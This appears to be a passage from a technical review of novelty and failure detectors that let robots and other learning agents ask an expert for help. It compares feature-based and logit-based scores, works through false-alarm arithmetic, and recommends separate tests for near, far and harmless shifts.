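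The best detector also depended on the fault. Mahalanobis distance, computed here from the lander's position and motion instead of a network's features, reached 98.1% when the readings suddenly moved to a new range but averaged only 64.9% over all nine faults. If the readings arrive late, for example, each one looks normal by itself, so a detector has to compare it with what the lander was doing at the time.

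Mittag and colleagues varied the size of a fault for only one detector, PEDM, so they could not check whether detectors' rankings reverse as the fault grows. PEDM's AUROC rose from 60.8% to 92.7% as they exaggerated the lander's movements more.

### Robots that fail and robots that cope

Some control systems already apply thresholds to feature-based scores. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a beam controller that switches from a learned policy to a fallback when the Mahalanobis distance passes a threshold. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), a robot asks an expert for an instruction when its camera view is too unlike those in training. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses two Mahalanobis thresholds to sort a shop robot's states into familiar, mildly unfamiliar and very unfamiliar. This sorting works for near shifts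 only if they raise the distance at least a little.

Other researchers try to predict failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) treats failure prediction as novelty detection over time and trains its detector only on successful runs. But a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar setting, and stopping it there wastes the expert's time. *VLA-Scope* (2026) therefore uses one model to detect a change in the input and another to predict whether the robot will fail.

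*SAFE* (2025) has the clearest comparison of feature distances with output probabilities. It tests robot models that follow written instructions, both on tasks used to develop the failure detectors and on held-out tasks. Two of the models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, produce actions as tokens, so a detector can use the token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones.

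| Robot model | Tasks | Token probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Seen | 50.3% | 62.0% |
| OpenVLA | Unseen | 53.8% | 58.9% |
| π0-FAST | Seen | 61.3% | 93.6% |
| π0-FAST | Unseen | 69.4% | 83.8% |

Mahalanobis distance ranks first throughout, but its lead on unseen tasks is less than half its lead on seen ones. The image results would suggest the opposite, a lead that grows with the shift. On a third robot model, which has no token probabilities, Mahalanobis distance fell from 88.4% on seen tasks to 52.8% on unseen ones. These figures measure failure detection, so they are not directly comparable with results for novelty detection.

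Action probabilities can also be spread out in a familiar situation, which is mostly not a problem for class probabilities. An image in a benchmark usually has one correct label, but a robot may have several equally good ways to pick up a cup, and the probability is divided among them. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, allow for this by sampling many possible action sequences and measuring their entropy, which stays fairly low if the samples fall into a few tight groups.

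None of these experiments compares a logit-based score with a feature-based one on small and large shifts for the same agent. Nasvytis and colleagues show that detector rankings can reverse with shift size in sequences of actions, but neither of their two detectors is logit-based or feature-based. Whether the image rankings carry over to agents is therefore unknown, and the strong results for asking at random are a reason to doubt that they do.

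### A gate in numbers

Suppose the image results do carry over. Take two invented scores, each with its threshold set so that it flags 5% of familiar inputs. Score F behaves like a feature-based score and catches 90% of far cases and 30% of near ones. Score L behaves like a logit-based score and catches 60% of far cases and 50% of near ones. If a share q of the novel cases are near, the scores catch these shares of all novel cases:

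F: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q

L: 0.6(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.6 − 0.1q

The two are equal when near cases make up 60% of the novel ones (q = 0.6), and F is better below that. If 1% of 10,000 steps are novel, there are 100 novel cases.

| Near share of novel cases | Caught by F | Caught by L |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 | 58 |
| 60% | 54 | 54 |
| 90% | 36 | 51 |

A developer who does not know the mix may prefer L, because it catches at least 50 of the 100 cases whatever the mix is, while F could catch as few as 30.

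Either score also raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,900 familiar steps, or about 495. At a near share of 60%, only 54 of the 549 alarms are real, or about one in ten. An expert who gets this many needless questions may stop reading them carefully.

Müller and Hein's averages over 44 image networks also fix false alarms at 5%, so the same calculation can be done with real figures. Nearest-neighbour distance caught 64.9% of far images and 30.5% of near ones, while MSP caught 56.0% and 34.4%. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore catches more novel inputs overall unless more than about 70% of them are near. But Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features caught 77.0% of far images and 47.1% of near ones, more than either of the other scores. A developer should look for a score that does better on both kinds of shift before weighing one kind of miss against the other.

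A developer could instead choose what share of novel cases to catch and accept the false alarms that result. The FPR@95 figures in *RankOOD*, which follow OpenOOD's later convention, give the false-alarm rate when that share is 95%. The next table covers CIFAR-100 networks, and its last column gives the worst result across the six sets of new images.

| Score | Near average | Far average | Hardest set |
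|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.8% | 58.7% | 61.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.2% | 53.7% | 72.8% |
| ViM | 62.6% | 50.7% | 70.6% |

On average, MSP raises fewer false alarms than ViM when catching near-shift images and more when catching far-shift ones. But a gate has only one threshold, which must be strict enough for the hardest set if the gate is to catch 95% of every set. By that standard, MSP and relative Mahalanobis distance are about equal, and both beat ViM and nearest-neighbour distance. Even the better two would raise more than 6,000 false alarms in 9,900 familiar steps, so no gate built on these networks could catch 95% of novel inputs with a reasonable number of false alarms.

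An agent can reduce false alarms by waiting for several high scores before asking for help. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot policy hands control to a second model, Astra, when at least four of its last five scores pass a threshold. A single score above a higher threshold triggers the handover immediately. The score predicts whether the policy needs help, but an agent could apply the same rule to a novelty score.

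If errors at successive steps were independent, the four-in-five rule would reduce a false-alarm rate of 5% per step to 0.003% per stretch of five steps. It would also make the gate less likely to catch near cases. Using F's invented rates, the chance of an alarm for a near case would fall from 30% at a single step to 3% over five steps, while for a far case it would rise from 90% to 92%. Successive steps are usually similar, so the real effects would be smaller. But Römer and colleagues found that alarms based on a single step flagged most successful runs, and that summing the scores over recent steps greatly reduced this.

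### When one kind of miss costs more

So far every miss has counted the same. Let a near miss cost c_near and a far miss cost c_far. L misses 20 percentage points fewer of the near cases than F does, and 30 points more of the far ones. L is therefore cheaper when

0.2 × q × c_near > 0.3 × (1 − q) × c_far

If missing a near case is as harmful as missing a far one, L again becomes the better choice once 60% of the novel cases are near. That threshold falls to a third if missing a near case is three times as harmful, and rises to 82% if missing a far case is three times as harmful.

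Suppose 50 of 100 novel cases are near, and missing a near case carries a penalty of 3 while missing a far case carries a penalty of 1. F misses 35 near and 5 far cases, for a total penalty of 110. L misses 25 near and 20 far cases, for a total of 95. L has the lower penalty despite missing more cases, because it misses fewer near ones.

Missing a near shift could do more or less harm than missing a far one. In a near shift, an agent's actions may look sensible enough that nobody intervenes, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin. A far shift could make a robot move unpredictably and cause damage immediately. None of the experiments in this section measures the two harms separately. Danesh and colleagues apply a fixed penalty for each step of help, and acknowledge that in practice the penalty can change with time and context.

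At a near share of 60%, with either score, the agent asks 549 questions to catch 54 novel cases. Even if the expert always prevents the mistake, a gate is worth using only if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a question. F and L produce the same number of false alarms here, so false alarms do not affect the choice between them.

### Asking if either score fires

Since F is better on far cases and L on near ones, an agent could use both and ask when either passes its threshold. This rule prevents an ordinary result on one score from cancelling an alarming result on the other, which can happen when a hybrid adds the scores together.

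Using both scores raises more false alarms than using one if each threshold still flags 5% of familiar inputs. If the two scores make mistakes independently on those inputs, together they flag 9.75% of them, or about 965 of the 9,900 familiar steps. To keep the total within 5%, the developer can set each threshold to flag only 2.5%.

How much each catch rate then falls depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow bell curves with the same spread for familiar, near and far inputs, F's catch rate falls from 90% to 83% on far cases and from 30% to 20% on near ones. L's falls from 60% to 48% on far cases and from 50% to 38% on near ones. The combined catch rate depends on how many cases both detectors catch.

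| Rule, with at most 5% false alarms | Far cases caught | Near cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| F alone | 90% | 30% |
| L alone | 60% | 50% |
| Either, greatest possible overlap | 83% | 38% |
| Either, independent misses | 91% | 50% |
| Either, least possible overlap | 100% | 58% |

If the two scores miss cases independently, the combination does about as well as F on far cases and L on near ones. If the weaker score catches only cases that the stronger one also catches, splitting the budget adds no new detections, and the combination does worse than F on far cases and L on near ones.

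The two scores may also raise false alarms on the same familiar inputs, in which case the developer can loosen both thresholds until the combined false-alarm rate reaches 5%. It is therefore better to measure the combined rate on familiar data than to add the two rates. The split also need not be even. A developer who worries most about missing near-shift inputs could give L the larger share of the false alarms.

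Römer and colleagues tested such a rule on five robot tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope. One score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and the other is the entropy of its sampled actions. They compared raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold with raising one only when both do. A threshold can be constant for the whole run or time-varying, with a separate value for each step.

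| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Both fire | Time-varying | 91% | 65% |
| Either fires | Constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either fires | Time-varying | 100% | 5% |

The "both" rule and the "either" rule can each catch just over 90% of failures, but at that level the "both" rule raises no alarm on 65% of successful runs, compared with 43% for the "either" rule. Most failures apparently trigger both scores, so a second alarm adds little. The comparison does not appear to divide the allowed false-alarm rate between the two scores, so the "either" rule might do better with thresholds set for the pair. Römer and colleagues still recommend the "either" rule where a missed failure could injure someone or damage something expensive.

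These results do not settle the choice between F and L. Some successful runs were in altered settings, and requiring both scores to detect a shift helps to ignore such harmless novelty. But this rule would miss near shifts that only L detects.

### Testing the gate before use

A developer should test near, far and harmless shifts separately, because a single average over all novel data can hide an important weakness on one of them. For near shifts, they can leave some objects or tasks out of training and test on them. Far shifts could include a broken sensor or an entirely different setting. Harmless shifts might be new lighting, a different camera or a new background.

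The developer should confirm that a shift is harmless by running the agent without the gate and checking that it still succeeds. Römer and colleagues sort their runs by whether the setting was altered and whether the robot succeeded. On average, both of their scores were clearly lower for successes in altered settings than for failures in familiar ones. This difference lets a gate allow some harmless changes and still detect failures.

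Two scores set to the same false-alarm rate on the original data can raise different numbers of false alarms after a harmless shift. Suppose new lighting affects 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, and F flags 40% of those while L flags 10% (again, invented figures). Each score also flags 5% of the other 8,900 familiar steps, which adds 445 false alarms. F then raises 845 in total and L raises 545.

The developer should first set the threshold on familiar runs, then keep it fixed for all three tests. If the threshold changed with each test set, the results would come from several different gates, and the agent could use only one of them. The useful figures for each kind of shift are the share of cases caught, the number of questions the agent asked, and how often the alarm came before the mistake.

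The false-alarm rate per step is a poor guide to the rate per run. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 5% of steps, 99% of 100-step runs would contain at least one. When a question interrupts the whole task, the developer should limit the share of normal runs with any false alarm, as Nasvytis and colleagues do.

Scores can also drift during a normal run. One of Mittag and colleagues' detectors distinguished late steps from early ones in undisturbed landings with an AUROC of 81.2%, so it looked good at detecting faults that began partway through. When the researchers compared disturbed and normal runs at the same steps, its average AUROC fell from 90.1% to 53.9%.

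Each shift needs enough independent runs. With 20 runs, a measured catch rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish F from L on near cases. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 runs. Steps from the same run resemble each other, so counting them as separate cases would make the result look more certain than it is.

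Every gate should also be compared with asking at random, using the same number of questions, because random asking did so well in the experiments by Trinh's and Danesh's teams. If the gate does no better on near shifts, its score doesn't identify useful moments to ask there, even if its AUROC is good. When no test data exist, Danesh and colleagues' rehearsal with a weakened agent can help to choose how often to ask. But it can't replace tests on near and far shifts, because the weakened agent still works on the training tasks and sees nothing new.
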